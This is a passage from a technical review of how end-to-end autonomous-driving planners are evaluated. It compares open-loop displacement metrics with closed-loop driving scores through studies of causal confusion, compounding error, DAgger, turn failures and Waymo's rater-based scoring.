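*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) had described a related problem several years earlier, using the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded driver well, but when it drives the car itself it never brakes, because the light comes on only once the car is braking. A network trained with the dashboard hidden has to learn to brake for the pedestrian in front of the car, so it drives better despite having less information.

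This is causal confusion, in which the imitator relies on something that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. Testing on more recordings of the same kind does not expose the mistake, because the light comes on whenever the driver brakes in those recordings too.

The most common misleading cue is the expert's previous action. Suppose an expert switches between accelerating and braking once every ten seconds, and a camera records ten frames per second. A policy that repeats the expert's previous action matches the expert in 99 frames out of 100. If that policy controls the car, it repeats its own first action forever.

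de Haan and colleagues tested this on the video game Pong by adding a symbol for the previous action to each image. The imitator's error on unseen recordings fell, but so did its score when it played. They also reproduce results from an earlier study of driving in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted unseen recordings better than one that did not, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 compared with 0.989. But it drove about half as far, 145 compared with 269 on the study's distance measure, and had nearly twice as many collisions.

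*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. A similar fault, the inertia problem, occurs when a policy learns from the recorded speed that a stopped car stays stopped. Researchers disagree about the cause. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), one earlier work rejects causal confusion as the explanation and attributes the problem to the unfamiliar situations that a policy's own actions create. Under either explanation, a policy can have a low open-loop error and still drive poorly.

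AD-MLP is an extreme case because it receives no camera images. VAD with motion data is a better example because it had both the images and the shortcut. To test whether a policy relies on a shortcut, de Haan and colleagues recommend intervening on the suspected cue. Switching on the dashboard light by hand would not make a human brake, so a policy that brakes in response has learned the wrong cause.

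### Is the dataset at fault?

Defenders of open-loop testing can reply that nuScenes is too easy. Li and colleagues classify 73.9% of its data as straight driving, where keeping the current speed and direction is usually enough. On harder roads, a planner without cameras should do badly in open loop as well.

Results on Bench2Drive seem to support this reply. AD-MLP's L2 error was 3.64 metres, compared with 0.91 for VAD. In closed loop, AD-MLP completed none of the 220 routes and had a Driving Score of 18. Löwens and colleagues note that the benchmark's developers attribute the change from the nuScenes results to a smaller share of straight driving.

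Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue explicitly in *DriveE2E* that matching a recorded human driver does not measure driving ability. They recreated 800 traffic scenarios from 15 busy Beijing intersections in the CARLA simulator, then tested both how closely planners matched the recorded human and how well they drove in the simulator.

| Planner | L2 error | Routes completed | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|
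| VAD | 0.89 m | 35% | 62 |
| MomAD | 0.98 m | 30% | 61 |
| UniAD | 1.08 m | 47% | 78 |
| TCP | 2.56 m | 10% | 48 |
| AD-MLP | 8.36 m | 1% | 29 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that open-loop evaluation still has value when the scenarios are complex enough. In their results, it identifies the two worst drivers but misranks the three best planners. UniAD has the largest L2 error of those three, yet it drives best by a wide margin. The seven models compared earlier on Bench2Drive show the same limit.

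AD-MLP's errors are also too large for difficult traffic to fully explain. In DriveE2E, its plans were off by 4.98 metres after one second. A planner that assumed constant velocity would be off by ½at², so an error that large would require the average sample to have an acceleration of about 10 metres per second squared, roughly that of an emergency stop. AD-MLP had the car's speed, so it should have done much better. A problem with its training or inputs more likely explains the errors, so these results may exaggerate how much a harder dataset helps.

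nuPlan offers a better test, because its evaluation scenarios come in similar numbers from 14 categories, so ordinary straight driving should not dominate. PDM-Open, which led on open-loop score there but drove poorly, has no information about other vehicles, only its own motion and the centre line of its route. *Prediction-Driven Motion Planning* (2025) reports an open-loop score of 82.87 for SceneMotion, a newer forecasting model, which is still below PDM-Open's 86.

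Dauner and colleagues also tested PDM-Open with fewer inputs. When it received only the car's current motion, its open-loop score fell to 69, below the 82 and 83 of two learned planners that received the map and traffic. The reply is therefore partly right. On nuPlan, a planner needs some information about the road to match the human closely, but it needs none about the traffic.

The same experiment produced the pattern that de Haan and colleagues describe. When Dauner and colleagues added the previous two seconds of motion to the current motion, the open-loop score rose from 69 to 72, but the closed-loop score in reactive traffic fell from 51 to 38. PlanCNN, which receives no motion data, drove better than the other learned planners despite its lower open-loop score. Dauner and colleagues suggest that PlanCNN may drive better because it lacks this data.

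A harder dataset can thus make one shortcut less effective but leave another in place. Researchers can check for this by running a planner without cameras, or without information about traffic, on the same recordings. If the restricted planner matches the full one, the open-loop score is no evidence that the full planner used the missing input. On nuScenes, VAD's error is 2 centimetres larger than Ego-MLP's. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) reports that researchers still evaluate planners such as UniAD and VAD mainly by L2 error and collision rate on that dataset.

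## How much of the disagreement comes from multiple correct behaviours?

Tampuu and colleagues objected that open-loop scores penalise safe alternatives to the human's action. A weak correlation between those scores and driving ability does not confirm that objection, because a planner that relies on the human's recorded motion can score well and still drive badly, even where only one action is correct.

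No published study appears to have measured how much of the disagreement comes from alternative correct behaviours. Several studies have ruled out one cause or another, and their results suggest that small errors that build up during a drive can produce a large disagreement even without such alternatives. The clearest evidence that alternatives matter comes from rule-based planners on nuPlan.

### Five possible causes

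| Cause | Example | Score it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple correct behaviours | The model passes a parked van on the left and the expert passes it on the right | Open-loop |
| Waypoints the car never follows | A plan is 8 metres off after eight seconds, but the car follows only its first two seconds | Open-loop |
| Compounding error | A small steering error takes the car to a position the expert was never in, where the model makes larger errors | Closed-loop |
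| Traffic that does not respond | The model waits longer than the expert did, and a replayed car drives into it from behind | Closed-loop |
| Unfamiliar images | A model trained on real camera images misreads a simulated lane marking | Closed-loop |

Some of these causes occur together. For example, if a model chooses a different speed from the expert's, their paths differ most at the last waypoints, which the car may never follow.

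Simulated traffic that does not respond to the model's car can also hide the fact that open-loop tests penalise correct alternatives. Suppose a model waits two seconds longer than the expert at a green light so that a pedestrian can finish crossing. An open-loop test penalises the delay. In a simulation with replayed traffic, the car behind sets off when it did in the recording and hits the model's car, so the closed-loop score may fall too. The two scores then agree, even though the decision was safe. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, point out that replayed traffic can also make driving too easy, because a model can wait for a gap that the recording guarantees instead of negotiating for one.

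Unresponsive traffic cannot explain why the rankings reversed on nuPlan. Dauner and colleagues tested their seven planners in both replayed and reactive traffic, and no planner's score differed by more than 4 points between the two.

### How small errors grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of an imitator's mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the drive. Let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's action in the situations the expert encountered, which is what an open-loop test measures. Let T be the number of decisions in a drive, and let each moment of bad driving cost at most 1. If C is the expected total cost of a drive, then

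$$C(\text{policy}) \le C(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The worst case is a car that never gets back on course after its first mistake. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the calculation. The first mistake comes at decision t with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, because the policy must get the previous t − 1 decisions right. From then on, each of the T − t + 1 remaining decisions, including the mistake itself, costs 1. The expected extra cost is therefore

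$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(T-t+1)\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}T^2\varepsilon \quad \text{when } T\varepsilon \text{ is small}$$

Suppose a policy makes ten decisions per second and gets one in 10,000 wrong. The table compares a car that never recovers with one that recovers at the next decision.

| Length of drive | Decisions | Expected cost if it never recovers | Expected cost if it recovers at once |
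|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 100 seconds | 1,000 | 48 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 seconds | 10,000 | 3,679 | 1 |

When the drive lengthens from 10 to 100 seconds, the cost for the car that never recovers rises almost 100-fold. The growth then slows, because the cost cannot exceed the number of decisions.

Both cars have the same open-loop error rate, 0.01%, yet one does nearly 500 times worse than the other on the 100-second drive. This happens even though each situation in the example has only one correct action.

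Real drives fall between these extremes, depending on how easily a driver can correct a mistake. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) defines u as the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the policy has an error rate of ε in the situations its own driving leads to, the extra cost over a drive of T steps is at most uTε. On a wide, straight road u is small because a driver can steer back, but on a cliff road it can be as large as the cost of the whole remaining drive.

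### Training on the policy's own mistakes

The bound uTε requires a low error rate in situations the policy gets itself into, and an expert's recordings contain few of them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell therefore proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's drives.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
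4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain the policy and return to step 2.

If the policy drifts towards the kerb in step 2, it can learn from the expert's answers how to steer back. The expert can also share the driving in the early rounds, when the policy makes so many mistakes that, driving alone, it would mostly record situations a better policy would never reach.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game on a floating track that the kart could fall off. A policy trained only on a human's laps did not improve when given more of them, because the laps were similar and did not show how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds of training and never did after fifteen.

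In *Super Mario Bros.*, a policy trained by plain imitation often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped from a distance, so its recordings never showed what to do right next to an obstacle. Policies trained with DAgger got into that position during training and learned to escape.

According to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, DAgger cannot beat plain imitation in the worst case, because an expert's advice does not help after a mistake that nobody could correct. Yadav and Meisen also object that people cannot label enough situations by hand for large-scale driving.

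They instead let their model drive in simulation for short periods and trained it to return to the recorded path. Compared with ordinary training, this lowered collision rates by up to 27.0% on nuScenes and up to 79.5% at busy intersections in the DeepScenario dataset. The model still had only one correct path per scene to learn from, so the improvement did not come from accepting alternative paths.

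### One expert with few alternatives

The 2018 experiment by Codevilla and colleagues comes close to a test with only one correct behaviour. The expert was a single program that drove at a steady 35 km/h on straight roads. The models controlled only the steering and followed navigation commands, so they could not take a different route or drive at a different speed. The open-loop recordings came from the same town and weather as the driving tests, so unfamiliar images should have affected both the open-loop and driving scores.

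Squared error correlated only weakly with driving success. Adding images from the side cameras roughly doubled the correlation, although the expert and the error formula did not change. The side cameras added no new correct behaviours, so models that could not steer back from a wrong heading probably caused much of the original disagreement.

The error formula was another cause, since mean absolute error did better than squared error on the original recordings.

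These results show that open-loop scores can be poor predictors of driving ability even when there are few correct behaviours. Human drivers differ in their choice of lane, speed and timing, but the results do not show how much having several correct behaviours matters in recordings of human driving.

### Good driving with a low score

Compounding error makes a model drive worse than its open-loop score suggests, so it cannot explain why a planner that drives well gets a low open-loop score. On nuPlan, the rule-based planners PDM-Closed and IDM drove better than every purely learned planner but had the two lowest open-loop scores, so the open-loop score failed to measure their driving ability.

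It is harder to say how much of the penalty is for safe alternatives. PDM-Closed fell 58 points short of a perfect open-loop score, and PDM-Hybrid recovered 42 of those points by changing only waypoints that the car never followed. Some of the original waypoints may have described a safe alternative, such as driving on at a steady speed where the human slowed down. Others may have been bad, because PDM-Closed assumes that all other road users keep their current speed and direction and checks only the first four seconds of its eight-second plan for safety.

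Researchers could separate correct alternatives from real faults by making the car follow each eight-second plan to the end without replanning. If a low-scoring plan leads to a safe and lawful drive, it was a correct alternative to what the human did. If the car crashes, the plan had a real fault, though one that replanning would normally correct. Dauner and colleagues did not run this test.

### Unfamiliar images and longer drives

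*BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results into two parts. One is the change in images when a model moves to a new simulator. The other is "objective mismatch", where training rewards a model for a good complete plan, but a car in closed loop follows only the beginning of each plan before it gets a new one. The paper's simulator, also called BridgeSim, runs models trained elsewhere in scenes from several driving datasets.

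To isolate the effect of images, the researchers kept the car on its recorded path and changed only the images given to the model. The model's plans moved much further from the expert's path. The researchers then trained a network to translate the features a model extracts from one kind of image into those it would extract from the other. This reversed much of the damage, so they concluded that the image problem is largely recoverable.

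For the other part, they took five models that plan four seconds ahead, gave each an open-loop score, and then let it drive for 4, 8, 12 or 16 seconds. The correlation between the open-loop score and driving quality fell sharply once the drive lasted longer than the plan. Five models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

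This decline cannot be explained by a metric that penalises correct alternatives to the expert's driving. The open-loop test used EPDMS, the extended version of NAVSIM's PDM Score. EPDMS does not measure distance from an expert, so a plan can get full marks for passing a van on either side. The image change cannot explain the decline either, because both tests used the same simulated images. Compounding error is a better explanation, since errors have more time to grow in a longer drive.

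Two related models show the same problem. DiffusionDriveV2, a version of DiffusionDrive refined by reinforcement learning, scores higher than the original on NAVSIM. In BridgeSim's reactive traffic, however, its driving score was 31.9, compared with 45.3 for the original.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to repair the models without retraining them. Their method corrects the image features, re-rates each model's candidate plans and keeps the previous plan unless a new one is better. It raised the driving scores of three models by 17 to 22 points in reactive traffic. The improvement is weaker evidence about the cause, because the method received the map and the motion of other road users and rated plans with much the same formula as the final test.

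They conclude that objective mismatch is the main cause of the gap. But they use the term to cover compounding error, poor choices among candidate plans and failure to anticipate how traffic will react, so the result does not show how much of the gap each one causes.

### Leading models that fail simple turns

In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) found a large gap in one of the most basic manoeuvres, a turn of about 90 degrees. They collected 269 of these turns from HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey, three closed-loop simulators that reconstruct scenes from real recordings.

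Four of the tested models also had results on NAVSIM. The researchers counted a plan as successful if it turned the car at least half as far as the human had turned, kept it on the road in the right direction, ran no red light and caused no collision. Between 86% and 95% of the models' plans succeeded. The table shows how many turns the same models completed when they drove the car.

| Model | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
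|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| DrivoR | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| AutoVLA | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 54% | 41% | 51% |

Multiple correct behaviours cannot account for this gap, because neither test penalised a model for choosing a different lane or speed from the human's. The closed-loop test was more lenient in one respect, because it ignored red lights. A model failed a turn only if it left the road, caused a collision, did not take the turn, stalled or never reached the junction.

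The NAVSIM test was easier partly because in about half of the samples the human had already begun to turn, and the models almost always continued the turn. At-fault collisions with other vehicles made up only about a tenth of the closed-loop failures, so traffic that does not respond was not the main cause. Gao and colleagues also compared real and reconstructed images on AlpaSim. The garage model planned wrongly in 4 of 182 frames with one kind and 5 of 182 with the other, so unfamiliar images did not explain its failures.

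Letting garage drive itself made more difference. When the researchers placed it at positions from the human's drive, 2–3% of its plans inside junctions strayed more than a metre from the human's path, compared with 12% when it drove itself.

### Turning the car by four degrees

To find out which errors matter, Gao and colleagues took turns that a model normally completed and rotated the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction, changing nothing else. A car that stays 4 degrees off course is 0.7 metres to the side after 10 metres, so the model has to correct the error quickly.

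Rotating the car towards the inside of the turn caused garage to fail 3 of 17 turns and the researchers' own model to fail 5 of 27. Rotating it towards the outside caused WA-JEPA to fail 14 of 44. In each case, rotating the car the other way caused no failures. As a control, the researchers moved the car 5 centimetres sideways, which caused only one failure in 176 runs.

They then tried to rescue turns that models had failed. At each step, they measured the angle between the car's heading and the human's path, then rotated the model's plan by that angle. The typical correction was 0.7 degrees on AlpaSim and 1.8 degrees on Odyssey. These corrections rescued 36 of 71 failed turns, while rotating by the same angles in a random direction rescued only 3.

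A car can complete the turn without staying close to the human's path, even though this correction uses that path. The drives that succeeded also differed from it, typically by 0.27 to 0.65 metres and 2 to 6 degrees at the junction entry, depending on the model. The failed turns lacked a timely correction, rather than a close match with the human at the start.

Gao and colleagues' results fit compounding error well, because a model that plans properly from the human's position fails to correct its own small errors. But they do not claim to have found a single mechanism. Models failed on different sides, and the tests covered only a few dozen turns for each model.

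### Learning to turn

The researchers also trained a model to turn. They started with the lane-keeping model of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, which was not designed for turns at junctions. They retrained 5% of its parameters, first on recordings of human drivers and then with DAgger in AlpaSim, where a program with access to the map showed the model how to steer back to its lane.

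| Stage | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original lane-keeping model | 19% | 11% | 3% |
| After training on logs and DAgger | 76% | 56% | 47% |

On AlpaSim, training on logs alone raised the pass rate from 19% to 51%, and the DAgger stage then raised it to 76%. That stage also included new rules for controlling speed, but removing them made no clear difference to the turns. Leaving out the examples from the model's own driving lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 points on the three simulators, so these examples clearly helped but do not account for the whole gain.

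Training on artificial mistakes was less useful. The researchers pushed the car off course near junctions and trained the model to return. The model then handled 23 of 27 such pushes, while one trained equally long without them handled 14. But it did not complete more turns in ordinary driving on any of the three simulators, and on HUGSIM its completion rate was 17 percentage points lower. Most of these comparisons used a single training run, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but they suggest that a test with artificial disturbances may not show how well a model recovers from its own errors.

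### An experiment to isolate alternatives

BridgeSim and *LaWanle* show how large a gap can be when the open-loop score does not penalise alternative correct behaviours. To measure how much these alternatives add to the gap when the score is a distance from an expert, researchers would have to change only the reference.

Researchers could measure this in a simulator. An expert program would drive each scene several times from the same starting point, making a different safe choice each time, such as passing a van on the left, passing it on the right or waiting behind it. The researchers would score each model's plan twice, first against one of these drives picked at random and then against the drive closest to the plan, counting only the waypoints that the car follows. Each model would also drive the scenes once in closed loop, and the researchers would correlate both sets of scores with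 those same results. Any rise in the correlation could then come only from the change of reference.

The experiment would need a control, because the closest of several drives is always at least as near as one picked at random. The researchers could repeat it with the same number of expert drives that all make the same choice and differ only slightly in steering. If the correlation rises more with the varied drives, the extra rise measures the effect of including different choices.

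No published study appears to have done this. Codevilla and colleagues changed the recordings but kept the same expert behaviour. Dauner and colleagues changed the plans, and Gao and colleagues changed the car's heading and the images.

Even this experiment would not produce a single share that applies everywhere. In the simple model introduced earlier, q is competence, s affects only the open-loop error and t affects only the driving score. Suppose q has a variance of 4, alternative correct behaviours give s a variance of 2, and compounding error gives t a variance of 4. The squared correlation between the two scores is the share of the variation in the driving score that the open-loop score accounts for.

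| | With compounding error | Without compounding error |
|---|---|---|
| One expert choice as the reference | 33% | 67% |
| All safe choices as the reference | 50% | 100% |

Counting every safe choice as correct adds 17 percentage points when errors compound and 33 when they don't. The measured effect would therefore probably be larger in short drives, where errors have little time to grow, than in long ones.

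## Would more reference drives, or human ratings, make the comparison fair?

An average error penalises safe alternatives because a log contains only one drive. Researchers have tried three ways to accept more than one answer while keeping human behaviour as the standard. They let the model submit several plans, ask people to rate several plans, or compare the model's range of behaviour with that of people.

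### Several plans for one drive

The simplest repair lets the model offer K plans and counts only the one closest to the recorded drive. The score is the minimum average displacement error, or minADE:

$$\text{minADE}_K = \min_{k=1,\dots,K}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{(\hat{x}^{k}_t-x_t)^2+(\hat{y}^{k}_t-y_t)^2}$$

Here $(\hat{x}^k_t, \hat{y}^k_t)$ is the position in plan k at step t. A variant called minFDE uses only the last step.

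At the box in the road, a model that outputs one plan to the left and one to the right has a minADE of zero, whichever way the recorded driver went. If the model adds four plans that hit the box, its minADE is still zero, because an extra plan cannot raise a minimum. A car that picked one of those six plans at random would crash two times out of three. A model that outputs only a safe pass on the left averages a minADE of 1.5 metres when drivers split evenly, so it scores worse than the model with four collisions.

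A model can even get a low minADE without looking at the road. Fifteen parallel paths, half a metre apart, cover a road 7 metres wide, so one of them is always within 25 centimetres of a driver who travels at the expected speed.

The same weakness appears in traffic simulation. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which each entry simulated every scene 32 times. An entry called JointMultiPath++ had a minADE of 2.05 metres, better than the 2.50 metres of a forecasting model that submitted the same run 32 times. But JointMultiPath++ matched the recordings much less closely on collisions, scoring 0.57 compared with 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match.

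A car can follow only one plan, so it also has to choose well. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a planner that produces 64 candidate plans and learns from the one closest to the expert's, which avoids averaging plans that go left with plans that go right. A second network then rates the candidates and picks one. A closer look at the camera images along each candidate's path helped more when the second network used it to choose a plan than when the first network used it to improve the plans. minADE does not measure better choices, because it depends only on the set of candidate plans. If researchers score only the chosen plan, K is 1 and the measure is ADE again.

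### Asking people to rate the alternatives

Human ratings can separate good alternatives to the recorded drive from bad ones. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) present *WOD-E2E*, a Waymo dataset of 4,021 unusual driving situations, each 20 seconds long. They searched Waymo's logs for 11 categories of event, such as construction zones, debris and cars cutting in, and human reviewers then discarded about 70% of the results. Waymo's software drove in some of the recordings, so the recorded driver is not always a person.

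The ratings come from a four-step process:

1. Labellers mark the earliest moment at which the event is visible and the car has begun to respond.
2. A motion-forecasting model generates up to 64 plans for the next five seconds. Software sorts them by the decision they involve, such as braking or changing lanes, and selects a varied set, usually fewer than 12.
3. Labellers choose three of these. At least one must be a good plan, and the others should show different behaviour, which may be worse.
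4. They rate each plan from 0 to 10. A plan starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. Labellers can deduct more when several faults occur together.

Two quite different plans can therefore both score 10, but they couldn't both get a perfect score if they were measured by distance from a single log. However, the written rules deduct little for danger. A plan whose only fault is a near miss scores 8, the same as a plan that brakes needlessly and makes slow progress.

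Labellers also judge a plan rather than the drive that would follow from it. They can step through the recording and compare each plan with what other road users did next, but those road users do not react to the plan. Knowing what happened may also make caution look like a fault, such as when a driver brakes for a pedestrian who then stays on the kerb.

The choice of moment is also a problem because the car has already begun to respond by then. The model under test receives the car's recent speed and acceleration, so it could infer part of the answer from them, as planners without cameras did on nuScenes.

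### From ratings to a score

A model's plan will rarely match a rated plan exactly, so Waymo's Rater Feedback Score (RFS) allows some tolerance. For a rated plan with rating s, the score is

$$s \times 0.1^{\max(r-1,\,0)}, \qquad r=\max\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{along}}}{\tau_{\text{along}}},\ \frac{\Delta_{\text{across}}}{\tau_{\text{across}}}\right)$$

Here Δ is the distance between the two plans, measured along and across the direction of travel, and τ is the tolerance in each direction. If the rated plan starts at 11 metres per second or more, the tolerances are 4 metres along and 1 metre across after three seconds, and 7.2 metres along and 1.8 metres across after five seconds. They shrink at lower starting speeds, to half those values below 1.4 metres per second.

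Xu and colleagues compute this for all three rated plans, take the highest result at three seconds and the highest at five, and average the two. They raise any result below 4 to 4. The table shows the score when r is the same at both times and only one rated plan is nearby.

| Distance as a multiple of the tolerance (r) | Near a plan rated 10 | Near a plan rated 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 or less | 10 | 6 |
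| 1.1 | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| 1.2 | 6.3 | 4 |
| 1.4 | 4 | 4 |

The score falls steeply outside the tolerance. At high speed, a plan that ends 1.8 metres to the side of a perfect one can keep full marks, but at 2.5 metres it gets only about 4 of the 10 points for its final position.

A safe plan that nobody rated can therefore get the lowest score. The driver who sets off one second late and stays 10 metres behind would get a 4, unless one of the other two rated plans also involved waiting. A plan that labellers rated 2 also gets a 4, so the lowest score doesn't show whether people judged a plan dangerous or never saw it. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, labellers had rated staying in the lane and changing lanes, and a model that drove fast between the two got a 4. That score may have been right, but no labeller had rated the model's plan.

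The tolerance can also let a plan that crashes score as well as a safe one. Suppose a car travels at 11 metres per second and will reach the box in five seconds. Labellers give 10 to a plan that passes 1.5 metres to the left. A plan that drives straight into the box is 1.5 metres from the safe plan at five seconds, which is within the 1.8-metre tolerance. It also scores 10 if the safe plan has moved less than a metre sideways by three seconds.

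Rating the collision as well might not help. The formula in the paper gives the model the highest of its three results, so the model still gets the 10 from the safe plan. Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, the page with the competition rules, instead gives the model the rating of the closest plan, which here would be the collision's low rating.

### Can a model beat the recorded driver?

*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the recorded drives score 8.13, less than full marks, on the 479 validation scenes, whose ratings are public. Scoring them by distance from the log would have given them a perfect score by definition.

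*MindVLA-U1* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 8.20 on the same scenes and concludes that its model surpassed experienced human drivers for the first time. That conclusion is too strong, because Waymo's software produced some of the recorded drives, and some good drives may lose points for being too far from the three rated plans. Sun and colleagues, who had annotators look for new threats in planned paths, show a scene in which the rated plans did not cover what the recorded driver did.

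Scores also tend to be lower on the test scenes, whose ratings Waymo keeps secret. An early version of Poutine scored 8.12 in validation and 7.91 in the test, and MindVLA-U1's published test score is 7.87. To compare these test scores with the recorded driver, researchers would need the recorded drives' scores on the same scenes.

Poutine won the 2025 competition with a test score of 7.99. Waymo held no formal competition in 2026, according to Waymo's *Challenges*, but kept the leaderboard open. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) reported 8.135, the highest published score as of October 2026, for a system based on NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo 1.5. GGDriver scored 8.110 in November. If every test scene counted equally, a change from 10 to 4 on about six of the 1,505 scenes would account for the difference between these two systems.

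Some of the progress comes from training on RFS itself. Rowe and colleagues used it as the reward for reinforcement learning on fewer than 500 rated scenes, which raised Poutine's test score from 7.91 to 7.99. Xu and colleagues regard such gains as evidence that reinforcement learning works well when its reward matches the test. But a model trained this way may also learn to exploit the score's tolerances, which could not be detected from RFS alone.

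### Ratings and displacement error

Xu and colleagues plotted RFS against ADE for 19 competition entries and found only a mild tendency for models that did well on one to do well on the other. A table in a later paper, *DriveMA* by Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), allows a closer look at ten models.

| Model | RFS | ADE over 5 s | Rank by RFS | Rank by ADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveMA-4B | 8.079 | 2.670 m | 1 | 3 |
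| DriveMA-2B | 8.060 | 2.616 m | 2 | 1 |
| RAP | 8.043 | 2.646 m | 3 | 2 |
| Poutine | 7.986 | 2.742 m | 4 | 4 |
| FROST-Drive | 7.856 | 3.565 m | 5 | 10 |
| UniPlan | 7.780 | 2.986 m | 6 | 8 |
| HMVLM | 7.737 | 3.072 m | 7 | 9 |
| DiffusionLTF | 7.717 | 2.891 m | 8 | 6 |
| AutoVLA | 7.557 | 2.958 m | 9 | 7 |
| Swin-Trajectory | 7.543 | 2.814 m | 10 | 5 |

The rank correlation between the ten models' order by ADE and their order by rating is 0.56. The same four models lead both rankings, but the order of the other six is almost reversed, with a correlation of −0.89. A developer who used ADE to choose among those six would pick the model with the lowest rating.

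The leaderboard measures ADE from the highest-rated plan instead of the recorded drive, so the ADE and RFS columns both depend on the labellers. Comparing them is therefore not a clean comparison between the log and ratings. RFS differs from ADE mainly because it gives credit for the other two rated plans, ignores small distances and limits the penalty for large ones.

The table also cannot show which measure better reflects driving ability. To check RFS, Xu and colleagues made three successive changes they expected to help a simple model in unusual situations: training on the new dataset, adding cameras, and generating several plans at test time. The score rose from 7.14 to 7.39. They did not let the models drive, because simulating the sensors realistically was too expensive.

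### Do highly rated plans avoid danger?

Sun and colleagues compared RFS with their own threat labels for 151 of the validation scenes. They sorted plans into ten groups by RFS and found that 40% of the plans in the highest group still added a threat that the recorded drive did not have. That figure is rough because, with so few scenes, each group is small. RFS tracked the threat labels less well than displacement error did.

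The labels are deliberately strict. Annotators flagged any plausible new threat, including risks that might arise after the plan ended, so a flagged plan would not necessarily have crashed. They also used the recorded drive as the reference, but did not penalise a plan merely for differing from it.

Annotators disagreed even on this simpler question. Three from the research team gave the same answer in 79% of cases. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.71, on a scale that corrects for chance agreement and where 1 is perfect agreement. Two annotators from outside the team were less consistent, because they found it hard to imagine the car's motion from a path drawn on an image. Similar difficulties could affect ratings from 0 to 10, although Waymo's labellers had better tools.

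Sun and colleagues also looked at whether the same scenes were hard for different planners. The worst tenth of scenes for Poutine and for RAP overlapped by 56% when measured by displacement error, but by only 25% when measured by RFS. The researchers attribute the lower overlap to noisy ratings and too few rated plans. But the planners may instead have different weaknesses, in which case a low overlap would not be a fault in the score.

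Some researchers ask which of two plans is better, so they don't need a numerical scale. *DriveJudge* (2026) tests driving scores on 862 such pairs. The language model GPT-4 chose the better plan in each pair, and people checked its choices. The researchers removed pairs without a clear preference, which makes the labels more reliable. But this also removes pairs of equally good plans, so the test cannot show whether a score rates such plans equally.

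### Comparing whole ranges of behaviour

In the competition that Montali and colleagues describe, a model receives about one second of a recorded scene and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. It moves every car, cyclist and pedestrian, including the ego vehicle. The realism score measures how probable the recorded behaviour is, based on the 32 runs.

The score compares nine features, among them speed, distance to the nearest object, collisions and distance to the edge of the road. For each feature, the researchers sort the simulated values into a histogram. If $p_t$ is the share of simulated values in the same bin as the recorded value at moment t, the feature's score for a scene is

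$$m = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

The realism score is a weighted average of these results over all features and scenes. Collisions and road departures count double.

This solves two of the problems with average error. First, the features don't include coordinates. If the obstacle in the middle of the road were a stopped car, passing it on the left or the right would give nearly the same speed, clearance and distance to the road edge, while hitting it would count as a collision. Second, the histogram pools values from different moments, so setting off a second late lowers a car's score only slightly. Montali and colleagues pooled the values this way so that a model would not have to reproduce behaviour at exactly the recorded times. As a side effect, a copy of the recording scores 0.722 instead of 1, and they treat 0.722 as the practical maximum.

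| Simulated traffic | ADE | minADE | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the recording | 0 m | 0 m | 0.722 |
| MVTE, the 2023 winner | 3.86 m | 1.67 m | 0.645 |
| MTR+++ | 2.13 m | 1.68 m | 0.608 |
| Wayformer, same run 32 times | 2.50 m | 2.50 m | 0.575 |
| Constant velocity | 7.92 m | 7.92 m | 0.287 |

MVTE was the most realistic entry in the competition, even though its runs were on average farther from the recording than those of MTR+++ and Wayformer. Entries with a lower minADE tended to be more realistic, but Montali and colleagues found no such trend for ADE.

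Because the score averages probabilities over scenes, it can also rank a model that copies only the majority above one that matches human behaviour exactly. Suppose 70% of drivers wait at a turn and 30% go, and the only feature scored is whether the car is stopped. A model that waits in 70% of its runs gives the recorded behaviour a probability of 0.7 when the driver waited and 0.3 when the driver went, so it averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A model that always waits gets 1 when the driver waited and close to 0 otherwise, so it averages about 0.7. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities instead would reverse the order.

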